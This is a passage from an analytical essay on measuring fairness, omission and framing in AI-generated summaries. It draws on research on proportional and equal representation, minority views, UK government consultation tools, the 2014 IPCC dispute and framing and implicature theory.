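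A program called SumBasic chose 50 tweets for a summary, 27 by women and 23 by men. The summary under-represented men by the standard of equal representation, which requires 25 tweets from each group, but under-represented women by the standard of proportional representation, which requires 31 by women and 19 by men. It also failed a looser test of proportionality borrowed from US employment rules, under which a group is under-represented if its selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. SumBasic selected 1.08% of the women's tweets and 1.50% of the men's, so the women's rate was 72% of the men's.

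All 24 summaries in the study broke the equal rule for at least one group, 22 broke the proportional rule, and 18 failed the 80% test. Dash and colleagues declined to say which rule was best because different applications may need different ones.

Counting selected tweets is simple, but a language model writes new sentences, and one sentence can draw on several people. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, dealt with this by matching the words of a summary to the groups whose text they resembled. They defined Ratio Fairness, where each group's share of the summary matches its share of the source, and Equal Fairness, where all shares are the same. Users could also set any other target. For their experiments they used only the ratio version, with this test for each group *v*:

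share of summary(*v*) ≥ τ × share of source(*v*)

Here τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. At their setting of 0.8, the four assisted dying positions would need at least 48, 24, 16 and 8 of the 120 words. A summary that followed the equal rule perfectly, giving each position 30 words, would count as unfair because the supporters would be 18 words short.

Zhang and colleagues suggest setting τ to 0 when each group only has to appear, but the formula as written would then accept a summary that leaves a group out. It requires each group's share of the summary to be at least τ, and a missing group's share is zero. To ensure that every group appears, the formula would have to require a share greater than zero.

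The source shares in this test are based on word counts, not numbers of people. If participant 12 had written 550 words and the other eleven had written 50 each, participant 12 would be entitled to half the summary. Allocating space by word count is different from allocating it "in proportion to numbers", and in a consultation it favours organisations with time to write long submissions.

Word counts are also a poor guide to how well a summary represents people. *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) objects that proportional measures ignore repetition in the source, and that words such as "most" let a short sentence stand for many people. "Six supported it because people should decide for themselves" covers half the participants in nine words. The paper proposes a measure called Equal Coverage, which compares how well the summary covers each group's documents. *Improving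 Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization* (2025) sets out the calculation:

1. Estimate the probability that each sentence of the summary covers a given document, and average over the sentences to get that document's coverage.
2. Subtract the average coverage of all the documents.
3. Average these differences within each group, ignore the sign, and average across the groups. Zero means that the groups are covered equally well.

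Suppose a summary has one sentence for each of the first three positions and none for participant 12. Participants 1 to 11 each have a coverage of one third, and participant 12 has zero. With the four positions as groups, the measure is 0.097. If the analyst groups participant 12 with the other supporters, it falls to 0.025 for the same summary. Equal Coverage removes the problem of counting words, but someone still has to decide how to group the participants.

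Readers don't always judge a summary's fairness by the groups that researchers choose. In *Fairness for Whom?*, Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021) showed summaries with different balances of tweets to six people, without saying who had written the tweets. For tweets about the 2016 US election, the readers' sense of fairness matched the balance between pro-Republican and pro-Democratic tweets. For tweets about the MeToo movement, it did not correlate with the balance between men and women. The readers mostly judged those summaries by whether they represented the range of opinions. A study of six people aged 18 to 30 can't establish what readers in general want, but the result fits the assisted dying case, where a summary could balance men and women exactly and still leave out participant 12's position.

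### One set of models, two verdicts

FairNews is a collection of 742 articles about 181 news events, each covered by at least one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing publisher. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) used it to score 13 open models on five measures, including Equal Fairness and Ratio Fairness. For Equal Fairness, a classifier labelled each sentence of a summary as left, centre or right, and the score was the gap between the largest and smallest shares. For Ratio Fairness, the same classifier classified the whole summary, and the score was the distance between its confidence in each label and the mix of publishers in the source.

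| Measure | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal Fairness (lower is better) | Gemma-3 12B, 0.481 | Llama-3 70B, 0.613 |
| Ratio Fairness (lower is better) | Gemma-3 4B, 0.409 | Qwen2.5 72B, 0.589 |
| Share of sentences with a neutral tone (higher is better) | Qwen2.5 72B, 0.533 | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 3B, 0.356 |
| Share of named people, places and organisations kept (higher is better) | Gemma-3 12B, 0.103 | Llama-3 70B, 0.067 |
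| Change in sentiment towards those named (lower is better) | Qwen2.5 7B, 0.282 | Gemma-3 1B, 0.342 |

The two best models on Equal Fairness, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5 72B, were the two worst on Ratio Fairness. Across all 13 models, the rankings on the two measures had a correlation of about −0.68, so models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Someone could accurately call Qwen2.5 72B either one of the fairest models in the study or the least fair, so neither description means much unless the speaker names the measure.

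The difference between the two rules may not fully explain this reversal. Seventy-five of the events had exactly three articles, one from each side. For those events, both rules require giving each side a third of the summary, so the rankings should have been closer. The way Huang and colleagues measured fairness probably explains part of the difference. Their Ratio Fairness score treats a classifier's 90% confidence that a summary leans left as if 90% of the summary's content were left-wing. The labels for the source articles also came from ratings of the publishers, not from the articles themselves.

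When the models received equal numbers of articles from the left, centre and right, the centre's share of their summaries ranged from 4% to 22%, well below the third that both equal and proportional representation would require. If the classifier can recognise centrist writing, the summaries underrepresented the centre under either rule.

The researchers tried several prompts meant to reduce bias, and the summaries from all three model families then left out more of the people, places and organisations named in the articles. An instruction meant to balance the sides can therefore cause new omissions.

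### Do models leave out minority views?

News articles are a rough substitute for what citizens say in a consultation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* comes closer with DeliberationBank, which contains 3,000 opinions on ten public questions, along with 4,500 human judgements of summaries. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on these judgements to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a summary, then used it to score summaries by 18 models.

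To test how well summaries represent minority views, the study recruited 1,000 more people for each of two questions: whether the Trump administration's tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and how AI had changed people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The judge scored the summaries lower on representing those who said it did, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on the open question about AI. The judge's scale from 0 to 1 spans eight rating points, so 0.08 is about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale that the human raters used.

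The researchers also looked for minority views statistically. They converted each response into numbers that represent its meaning and picked out the 10% least like their neighbours. For tariffs, they did this separately for people with positive, negative and neutral views, so the method found unusual reasons as well as unusual conclusions. The average gaps were 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. When they picked the same number of people at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the result.

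The two methods found mostly different people. Of the people either method identified, under 10% were identified by both. One person who felt in the minority had written that they weren't sure about tariffs and that more data was needed, which many others had also said. The statistical method picked out someone who thought tariffs were good for conversations about race, and someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha. Neither thought they were in a minority.

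These examples make it harder to say that the models did something wrong. They were prompted for "an overall summary of the comments", with no rule about what to include, and few officials would mind if a summary of 1,000 comments left out a mention of kombucha. Some gap is expected if views should get space in proportion to how common they are, but the same gap is a fault if all views should get equal space. The random comparison shows that the gap is related to holding an unusual view, but it can't show how large a gap would be fair. The score also doesn't distinguish a missing view from one that the summary shortened or blurred.

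DeliberationJudge's scores are also imperfect. For representativeness, they had a correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings on the ten original questions and 0.20 on two new ones. The first figure is better than that of general-purpose models, which never got above 0.4 on any of the four qualities people rated, but it still leaves a lot of disagreement. A judge that is less accurate on unfamiliar questions might also be less accurate on unfamiliar opinions. The random comparison wouldn't reveal this, because people picked at random mostly hold ordinary opinions. The evidence that summaries represent unusual views less well is fairly consistent across models and questions, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

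The order in which the models received the opinions seems to matter little. The researchers checked two models, with 500 and 1,000 comments, and found no meaningful effect. Huang and colleagues also found no significant effect of article order in any of 195 tests.

### Testing a summary for omissions

Once someone has fixed the grouping and the inclusion rule, a checker can list the positions that the rule requires and look for each one:

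inclusion = required positions that appear / required positions

Take the original summary of the twelve statements and delete its last sentence, so that participant 12 disappears.

| Inclusion rule | Required positions | Number that appear | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every distinct position | 4 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Positions held by at least two people | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Positions held by at least three people | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

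Leaving out participant 12 is a fidelity error under the first rule but not under the other two. Rules about space work the same way, except that they require a minimum number of words instead of just a mention. At a tolerance of 0.8, proportional space would require eight words for participant 12 and equal space would require 24, so the omission would be an error under either rule.

A checker can prove each of these verdicts, but can't prove from the twelve statements that one rule is better than another. An argument for a rule has to rest on something else, such as what the official needs to know or what the department promised participants. People need to have that argument before anyone sees the summary, because afterwards participant 12 will favour the rule that includes every position, and a department that wants to defend its summary will favour a threshold.

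If nobody set a rule, a checker can still report which positions are missing and how many people held them, without counting the omissions as errors. The same caution applies to differences between groups, such as the party gap in the European Parliament debates, which came mainly from omissions. Some omissions are bad enough to be errors under almost any rule. A summary that mentioned only the six supporters would leave out five opponents in twelve and fail every rule in this section.

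## Which choices do the source statements leave open?

An inclusion rule can determine whether participant 12 appears in the summary. The summarizer must still decide where to place them, whether to give them a main clause or an aside, who shares their paragraph, and what to call their view, because the twelve statements don't settle these choices.

Media researchers call such decisions framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) gives a widely used definition: selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and emphasising them so that the audience is more likely to notice them, find meaning in them or remember them. This promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it morally or what to do about it. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in US news. Reports that used it presented civil wars abroad as problems, communist rebels as the cause and American support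 for the other side as the solution. Entman adds that writers may frame a subject without realising it.

Entman's definition of framing covers selection, so leaving a view out counts as framing, although an inclusion rule can make the omission a checkable error. His definition is narrower than "framing choice" in another respect, because it requires framing to promote something. Listing the four positions alphabetically is a framing choice even if the list promotes nothing in particular.

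### Order

These two summaries of the twelve statements contain the same sentences in reverse order:

> Six people supported assisted dying because people should decide for themselves how their lives end, and another would support it once the government has funded hospice care. Five opposed it, three because nobody should take a life and two because disabled and old people would come under pressure.

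> Five people opposed assisted dying, three because nobody should take a life and two because disabled and old people would come under pressure. Six supported it because people should decide for themselves how their lives end, and one would support it once the government has funded hospice care.

Both summaries get a perfect score on a claim-by-claim check. In the first, the opponents seem to be raising difficulties with a popular proposal, while in the second, the supporters seem to be answering a case already made against them. An opponent could complain that the first summary gives the case for the law before anything against it, and a supporter could complain that the second opens with the smaller group, but neither can point to a source statement that proves the order wrong.

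A department can avoid the argument by adopting a rule, such as putting the most common view first. The Independent Water Commission (2025), which ran the water review that used Consult, did this for many of its open questions. For example, when asked for their top priority for the water system, 361 people explained what they meant by "other". The Commission listed the five most common themes with their shares: nationalisation (19%), safe and clean water (16%), climate resilience (11%), holistic water management (10%), and regulation and accountability (9%). Under such a rule, anyone with the counts can prove that a theme is in the wrong place.

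The counts depend on how the themes were divided, though. Suppose the Commission had merged climate resilience with holistic water management. If no response mentioned both, the merged theme would have had 21% and topped the list, above nationalisation.

### Emphasis

A summary's emphasis can change while the order of its facts stays the same. "Five people opposed assisted dying, although seven would accept it in some form" emphasizes the opponents. "Although five people opposed assisted dying, seven would accept it in some form" reports the same counts but emphasizes the people who would accept the law. The first reads as a warning to the official and the second as encouragement, so each side has an obvious objection to one of them.

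Entman lists repetition, placement and familiar symbols among the ways to make something salient. Quotation can also make a point salient. Suppose a summary quotes participant 10 on the pressure that disabled people would face and paraphrases everyone else. The six supporters could object that the summary quotes only an opponent. Participants 7 to 9 could also object, because the quotation makes pressure look like the main argument against the law, when more opponents objected to taking a life.

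Rules that give positions equal or proportional space set only how many words each position gets. A writer can follow either rule exactly and still choose whom to quote and which view goes in the main clause.

### Grouping

Grouping can change the apparent result of a consultation. All three of these groupings of the twelve participants are accurate:

| Question used to group people | Groups | Likely headline |
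|---|---|---|
| Would they accept assisted dying in some form? | Seven yes, five no | A majority would accept it |
| Would they change the law now, before the government has funded hospice care? | Six yes, six no | Participants split evenly |
| What mattered most to them? | Six personal choice, three not taking a life, three the conditions in which sick people would choose | Half put personal choice first |

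Each grouping puts participant 12 with different people. Opponents could object to the first grouping because participant 12's "yes" depends on something that hasn't happened. Supporters could object to the second because it puts someone who accepts the principle with people who never would. The third puts participants 10 and 11 with a supporter, and those two might object that this makes their opposition look negotiable.

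Consult involves two decisions of this kind. The tool proposes a list of themes, which policy staff can edit before they approve it. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes, and a dashboard shows how often each theme occurs. The government's evaluations mainly test the assignment step, using the F1 score.

Here F1 combines precision, the share of the tool's themes that a reviewer also chose, with recall, the share of the reviewer's themes that the tool found:

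F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Consult Evaluation* (2025) is by the Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult. In its example, the tool assigns themes A and B to a response, and the reviewer assigns A, B and C. Precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The evaluators average F1 over all the responses. Swapping the tool and the reviewer leaves F1 unchanged, so F1 can also measure how far two people agree when neither is the standard.

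On the water review, Consult scored 0.79 against one group of human reviewers and 0.82 against another, according to the UK government's press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The two groups scored 0.74 against each other. The press release also says that Consult agreed with one or both groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These percentages aren't comparable, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

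The disagreement between the groups suggests that some responses have no single right theme, or at least none that practised readers can agree on. Participant 12 would be a hard case because one reviewer might choose "support for a change in the law" and "hospice care", while another might choose only "hospice care", for an F1 of 0.67. After Consult's first live trial, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, officials acknowledged in the UK government's *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* that assigning themes is subjective and that "humans don't always agree".

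Some assignments are still better than others. Reviewers also disagree because one of them has misread a response. The 125 reviewers who checked Consult's work on a consultation about disability benefits spent a median of 19 seconds per response, so they could have misread some. Filing participant 7 under "pressure on disabled people" would be a misattribution, even if reviewers often disagreed about other responses. An average F1 score doesn't separate such mistakes from real differences of judgement.

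On the benefits consultation, Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, and pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. Consult's higher score doesn't prove that it is better at the task, because the reviewers saw its themes first and then changed whatever they thought was wrong. They left the themes unchanged for 73% of responses. Suppose two reviewers each independently changed the themes for 27% of responses. Both would leave about 53% alone (0.73 × 0.73), and they would sometimes make the same change, but they would probably still match each other less often than either matched Consult. That could happen whether Consult's themes were good or bad. In the actual evaluation, two reviewers chose identical themes for 65% of responses. The Department for Transport tested a similar tool both with reviewers who could see its output and with reviewers who couldn't, which is a better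 way to find out how much seeing the output affects them.

The score also doesn't measure whether the list of themes was a good one. Reviewers on the benefits consultation chose "none of the above" for 4.5% of responses, so the list seems to have missed few common topics. But a list can cover every response and still favour one side. For example, a tool could sort the twelve participants perfectly into "would accept" and "would not accept", or into "change the law now" and "don't change it now". It would get an F1 of 1.00 either way, but one sorting would produce a majority and the other a tie.

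Differences over individual responses had little effect on the overall ranking of themes. Incubator for AI compared the ranking of common themes before and after the reviewers' changes and found that themes moved by half a place on average. Only four of 140 moved more than two places. A check for slant in a Consult summary should therefore start with how staff drew up the themes, then turn to how the model assigned them.

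One official in the Scottish trial said that Consult "takes away the bias and makes it more consistent". Consistency is useful because it stops one analyst from reading responses more generously than another, but a tool that uses one list of themes also applies any bias in that list to every response. In Nesta's *How does the public feel about AI analysing UK government consultation responses?*, 85% of 144 members of the public considered human oversight a necessary safeguard for Consult. The people who approve the themes work for the department that ran the consultation, which may have a preferred answer.

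### Grouping countries by income

A 2014 dispute shows how much can depend on the way countries are grouped. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, publishes a summary for policymakers with each major report, and governments must approve it line by line. In April 2014, their delegates met in Berlin to approve the summary of a report on cutting emissions. The draft showed emissions growth from 1970 to 2010 using the World Bank's four income groups, from low to high.

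This grouping made it easy to see that emissions from industrialised countries had started to level off in the latest decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries were growing rapidly. According to Pidcock (2014), in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics in the latest summary*, this was sensitive because emerging economies didn't want a document that highlighted their share of recent growth just before negotiations on a new climate agreement. A division into developed and developing countries would have put emerging economies in the same group as the poorest countries.

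China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and many other developing countries objected that income groups broke with the IPCC's usual practice and would be used to divide developing countries in the negotiations. The European Union, the United States and others defended the grouping as sound science. Raman's *Contentious issues at the Berlin climate change meeting*, which favours the developing countries' side, reports that the argument took up most of the week. In the end the delegates deleted the text and graphs from the summary, but the full report kept them unchanged.

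The argument was about the categories, and neither account describes a dispute over how much any particular country had emitted. Some objectors also criticized the method, saying that the draft distorted the comparison by keeping each country in one income group for the whole forty years, even if it had grown much richer. That complaint is partly checkable, because a statistician can regroup the countries year by year and see whether the trend changes. But no such calculation can show that income is a fairer basis for grouping than region or treaty status. Raman's *Developing countries express reservations over UN climate change report* records that Bolivia's delegate separated the two points, saying that the income groups might suit scientific results but not policymaking. Bolivia was one of twelve countries that formally registered reservations about the full report.

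Three articles in *Science* that July drew different lessons. David Victor and two other IPCC authors complained that a few countries could block findings that many scientists considered robust. In *Climate policy. Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) called this charge of government overreach "misleadingly simple" and wanted scientists and policymakers to talk more and earlier, according to National Geographic (2014). Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the group behind the report, wrote the third article. He said the real challenge lay in "the entanglements of facts and values" in *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, a statement from the Potsdam climate research institute (PIK).

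Deleting the passage wasn't neutral, because it hid a trend that the report's authors thought important. The delegates could have printed the figures under both groupings to show readers what changed. A consultation summary can give two of the groupings in one sentence: "Seven of the twelve would accept assisted dying in some form, but only six would change the law before the government has funded hospice care."

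### Naming

The twelve participants answered a question about "assisted dying". Some opponents of such laws prefer "assisted suicide", which the Christian Institute used in its headline about the Scottish bill. "Five people opposed assisted dying" and "Five people opposed assisted suicide" describe the same five people's view. An opponent could say the first phrase softens the act, and a supporter could say the second is unfair to someone already dying.

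Keeping to the question's wording is a sensible rule, but whoever wrote the question also chose that wording, and even a familiar term may not be neutral. Entman, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, gives the example of "affirmative action". Once most people use such a term, anyone who insists on another risks losing credibility or not being understood.

Naming reasons causes similar trouble. A summary could list participants 10 and 11 under "Protecting vulnerable people" or under "Fears about abuse". Supporters of the law could object that the first heading treats the danger as established, while participants 10 and 11 could object that the second presents their prediction as a feeling.

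Checking the source can show that some names are wrong. A summary that called participants 7 to 9 "religious objectors" would be wrong to give religion as their reason, because none of them mentioned it and many people without a religion also think nobody should take a life. It would also be an error to quote a participant as writing "assisted suicide" if they wrote "assisted dying".

### Effects on readers

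In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) tested how a strong form of emphasis affects readers in an experiment with 2,004 American adults. Each participant saw a mock page of twelve search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. Some participants also saw a 100-word AI summary that covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries used only material from the results on the page, so everyone had access to the same information.

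Participants then rated the subject on six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial. Those who saw the benefits summary rated it 0.38 points higher than people who saw no summary, and those who saw the harms summary rated it 0.40 points lower. The effects were 0.25 and 0.27 in Cohen's *d*, which is the difference in averages divided by the spread of the answers. At that size, a random person who saw the benefits summary would be more favourable than a random person who saw none about 57% of the time. The effect on each reader is modest, but it could matter if every official working on a bill reads the same summary.

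The summary's position on the page made less difference. Moving the harms summary from the middle to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes (*d* = 0.17). The same move for the benefits summary had an effect of 0.10, which could have been chance. Position had no significant effect on people's intentions or their support for policies.

Xu and colleagues' summaries were faithful to the results on the page, but some of those results were false, and the researchers corrected them with participants afterwards. A summary that leaves out a whole side would fail most inclusion rules, so the larger effects come from a more drastic change than switching the main clause. The placement test changed the position of the whole summary, not the order of views within it. The experiment therefore shows that selective but faithful text can change people's opinions, but it gives only weak evidence about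 which side a consultation summary should put first.

An older experiment kept the facts the same and changed only the wording. As Entman recounts, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the researchers said that one programme would certainly save 200 of them, 72% preferred it to a gamble. When they said instead that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it. The gap of 50 percentage points is much larger than anything Xu and colleagues found, but the participants had only an imaginary case to go on.

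A shopping study provides more direct evidence about order. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people product descriptions followed by an AI summary and customer reviews, in either order. People's judgements tended to follow whichever source they saw first. Reviews could still change an opinion formed from the summary, but the summary couldn't change one formed from reviews. The researchers rewrote some summaries to turn praise into criticism, so this wasn't a test of accurate text. If the result carries over to consultations, officials should read a sample of the responses before they read the summary. Participants also often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them, so asking officials whether a summary swayed them may not reveal much.

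Some readers are easier to influence than others. Entman points out that a frame in a text may have no effect on someone whose beliefs run against it, and the benefits summaries in Xu and colleagues' experiment had more effect on people who knew less about the subject. A summary might therefore sway a minister busy with other decisions more easily than it would a specialist in end-of-life law.

### True sentences with false implications

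One objection to the disease experiment is that a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, whereas "400 people will die" doesn't suggest that more might be saved. If people read the sentences that way, they got different information from the two descriptions, although both were accurate.

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how this happens. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), he imagined a teacher writing a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the student's English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly. The reader assumes that the teacher would have praised the student's philosophy if there were anything to praise, and concludes that the student is no good at it. Grice called a meaning conveyed without being stated an *implicature*.

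A summary of the twelve statements could mislead in the same way while passing a sentence-by-sentence check.

| Text in the summary | What the statements support | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "Some of those who feared pressure on disabled and old people opposed the law." | Both of them opposed it | Others with this fear did not oppose it |
| "Only five people opposed the law." | Five did | Five is a small number |
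| "Three people object to taking a life, but two worry about disabled and old people." | Both counts are right | The three are not worried about disabled and old people |
| The heading "Concerns about the law" above the views of participants 7 to 12 | Each view, described correctly | Six people opposed the law |

The statements contradict the conclusion in the first row, because both people who raised the fear opposed the law. They also contradict the conclusion in the last row, because participant 12 is a conditional supporter. The conclusion in the third row has no support, because participants 7 to 9 wrote nothing about disabled people. The "only" in the second row is a framing choice, because nothing in the statements could disprove that five is a small number.

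Grice noticed that a speaker can usually cancel an implicature without self-contradiction. "Some of those who feared pressure opposed the law, and in fact both did" is clumsy but consistent, so the false conclusion was never part of the sentence's literal meaning, and a strict checker would miss it. Grice thought the contrast in "but" is part of the word's conventional meaning, even though it doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. A writer can't cancel that contrast so easily, and one who doesn't intend it would do better to write "and".

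### Do these cases dissolve the distinction?

A sceptic could use these cases to argue against separating fidelity errors from framing choices. Every choice about order or emphasis suggests something to some reader. Putting the supporters first may suggest that they matter more, and putting a point in the main clause may suggest that it is the real news. If a suggestion can be false, then any framing choice can be an error, and whether it is one depends on the reader. On this view, "fidelity error" is only a name for the suggestions that nearly everyone notices.

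The sceptic's conclusion is too strong, although a claim-by-claim check does miss some things that mislead. Only some suggestions are about what participants said. If a summary suggests that six people opposed the law, readers can check the statements and find that this is false, but they can't use the statements to settle whether the supporters matter more. Many fidelity errors also don't depend on suggestion, such as a sentence that wrongly calls participant 12 an opponent.

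It makes more sense to treat misleading implications as a third class, with two conditions. Readers must actually take the false claim from the text, and the source statements must refute it or give it no support. A department could test the heading "Concerns about the law" as follows:

1. Write the suspected implication as a plain claim, in this case "Six people opposed the law."
2. Compare the claim with the source statements. If they support it, or if they couldn't settle it either way, the wording isn't misleading in this sense.
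3. Give the summary to one set of readers, and a version with the plainest possible wording to another. Ask both how many people opposed the law.
4. Compare the shares who answer "six".

The second set of readers matters because some people would assume participants 7 to 9 were religious after reading any accurate report of their view, and the summariser isn't to blame for that. If 60 of 100 readers answer "six" after seeing the heading, and 5 of 100 do so after seeing the plain version, the heading probably caused most of the misreadings.

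Researchers have already measured similar false impressions. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries led people to see polarised social media threads as balanced. A checker can count how a thread divides, so a reader's impression of the division can be wrong even if every sentence in the summary is true.

The test can also change how a choice is classified. Order is normally a framing choice, but if most readers assume that the first view is the most common, a summary that opens with participant 12's view misleads them about how many people hold it. Adding "one person" to the sentence makes the order a framing choice again.

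The sceptic still has a point that the border of this third class is unclear. If 15% of readers misunderstand a heading, it isn't obvious whether the heading is misleading, and officials may read it differently from members of the public. A department can partly address this by testing the summary on the people who will use it and reporting the share who misread it along with the verdict. If a single word causes the misreading, changing it is quicker than recruiting 200 readers for a test.

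## How does counting both together exaggerate bias?

Suppose a department tests Model A on 100 debates with equal numbers of people on each side. Checkers flag 30 of its summaries. In 28 they object to the framing, such as the order of the views or the choice of quotation, and in the other two they find a fidelity error.

| Reason for the flag | Favours supporters | Favours opponents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
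| Framing choice | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Fidelity error | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either | 15 | 15 | 30 |

A *combined score*, one number that counts fidelity errors and framing choices together, would put Model A at "30% biased". Most readers would take this to mean that the model often favours one side. Subtracting one side's total from the other's gives a different picture:

lean = (summaries favouring supporters − summaries favouring opponents) / all summaries = (15 − 15) / 100 = 0

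Model A has no measured lean and a 2% error rate. A model that slanted all 30 summaries towards the supporters would get the same combined score.

Thirty flags are too few to rule out a small lean. A model with no lean would split them 15 to 15 about 14% of the time, and a model that favoured supporters in 60% of its slanted summaries would still produce that split about 8% of the time.

A zero lean doesn't make Model A a good summariser either, because random slant is still a fault even though it isn't model bias. If Model A's summary of the assisted dying consultation favours the opponents, a summary of another debate that favours the supporters won't help participants 1 to 6.

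The framing part of the score also depends heavily on how readily the checkers flag summaries. Even a model that made no fidelity errors would have to put something first in each summary. If the checkers flagged every summary whose order one side might dislike, they would flag all 100, even if Model A put each side first exactly half the time.

### Changes of tone

Published figures can exaggerate bias in much the same way. In the first version of *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2025) measured how often summaries change the tone of their sources. They had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers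 counted a framing change whenever a summary's label differed from its source's, which happened in 21.86% of cases on average.

They also published how often each label turned into each of the others. Adding up those figures by direction gives this table:

| Source and model | Tone changed | More positive | More negative | Full reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 14.2% | 10.6% | 0.2% |
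| News, Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 12.0% | 10.1% | 0.2% |
| News, Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 11.6% | 10.3% | 0.1% |
| News, Phi-3 mini | 26.2% | 16.4% | 9.8% | 0.8% |
| Reviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0% | 7.9% | 8.1% | 1.6% |
| Reviews, Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 7.6% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| Reviews, Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 2.1% |
| Reviews, Phi-3 mini | 34.5% | 10.7% | 23.8% | 4.0% |

Changes from positive to negative, or from negative to positive, are the most like a reversed stance. They occur in less than 1% of each model's news summaries. About four-fifths of the other changes in news summaries are between neutral and negative, in both directions, and the rest are between neutral and positive.

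On reviews, GPT-3.5 Turbo is close to a real Model A, because it changed the tone of 16% of them but moved almost equal numbers each way. Phi-3 mini made reviews more negative more than twice as often as it made them more positive. Part of that gap could come from the reviews themselves, since a review that is already positive can only move down on a three-label scale. But the other three models summarised the same reviews without such a gap, so Phi-3 mini probably leans negative. The average of 21.86% combines both models' results as if they showed the same kind of problem.

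A summary can change the tone of its source without favouring a side. For example, making an interview about a war sound grimmer doesn't necessarily help either army.

Some of the recorded changes in tone may not be real. In one of the researchers' examples, a customer liked a tablet's apps and price but found the storage too small, was disappointed and decided to return it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary kept the praise for the apps, the complaints about storage, connection and battery, and the decision to return the tablet. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary left out some praise, such as how light the tablet was, but every claim in it comes from the review. Someone who considered the original review negative, because the customer was disappointed and decided to return the tablet, would see no change in tone.

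The judge's accuracy gives a rough idea of how common such cases could be. On 500 Amazon reviews, GPT-4o-mini matched the customers' star ratings, sorted into three classes, 92% of the time. Suppose it labels reviews and summaries with the same accuracy and makes its mistakes independently. Even if no summary changed its source's tone, exactly one of the two labels would be wrong in about 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08). That is as much change as the researchers reported for three of the four models on reviews. The real rate of false changes should be lower, because the judge will often misread a review and its summary in the same way. But the researchers tested the judge only on reviews, and interviews may be harder to label.

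### Should a summary ever change the tone?

Alessa and colleagues assume that any change of framing affects readers and that models should therefore avoid it. They rely on Kahneman and Tversky's work, including the experiment about the imaginary disease. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, added an experiment on shopping decisions to test this assumption. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or model-written summaries of them. Those who read the reviews would have bought the product in 52% of cases, and those who read the summaries in 84%.

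The effect is large, but the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes of framing. All of them had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, which the original four models did to only about 4% of reviews. The experiment is therefore good evidence that those changes can matter, but it provides hardly any evidence about the rest of the 21.86%.

An anonymous peer reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper objected that it "lumps together" factual errors and changes in tone and emphasis, some of which might be reasonable editorial judgement, and asked for a comparison with human summarisers. The researchers replied that they had picked tasks where editorial judgement should play little part, because a summary of a product review should keep the reviewer's verdict and all parts of an interview are equally valid. They agreed that the study couldn't show whether models are worse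 than people, but said that people couldn't write summaries on the scale at which companies use models. The area chair, who weighed up the reviews, accepted the argument about editorial judgement for product reviews but not for interviews, writing that if it were true "there would be no point in summarization."

The area chair's distinction makes sense for consultations too. A summary of participant 12's statement alone should keep their conditional support, just as a summary of a product review should keep the customer's verdict. But twelve people who disagree have no single tone for a summary to keep. A judge might label their combined statements neutral because six strong supporters and five strong opponents cancel out, but label an accurate summary negative because it devotes a few more words to the dangers.

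Small changes may still be harmful. The one-sided summaries in Xu and colleagues' experiment shifted attitudes without adding anything to the search results, and Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which ordinary chatbot summaries of historical events influenced people's social and political opinions. Alessa and colleagues therefore have good reason to measure changes of tone, but to call these changes a bias, they would also need to show that a model tends to make them in one direction.

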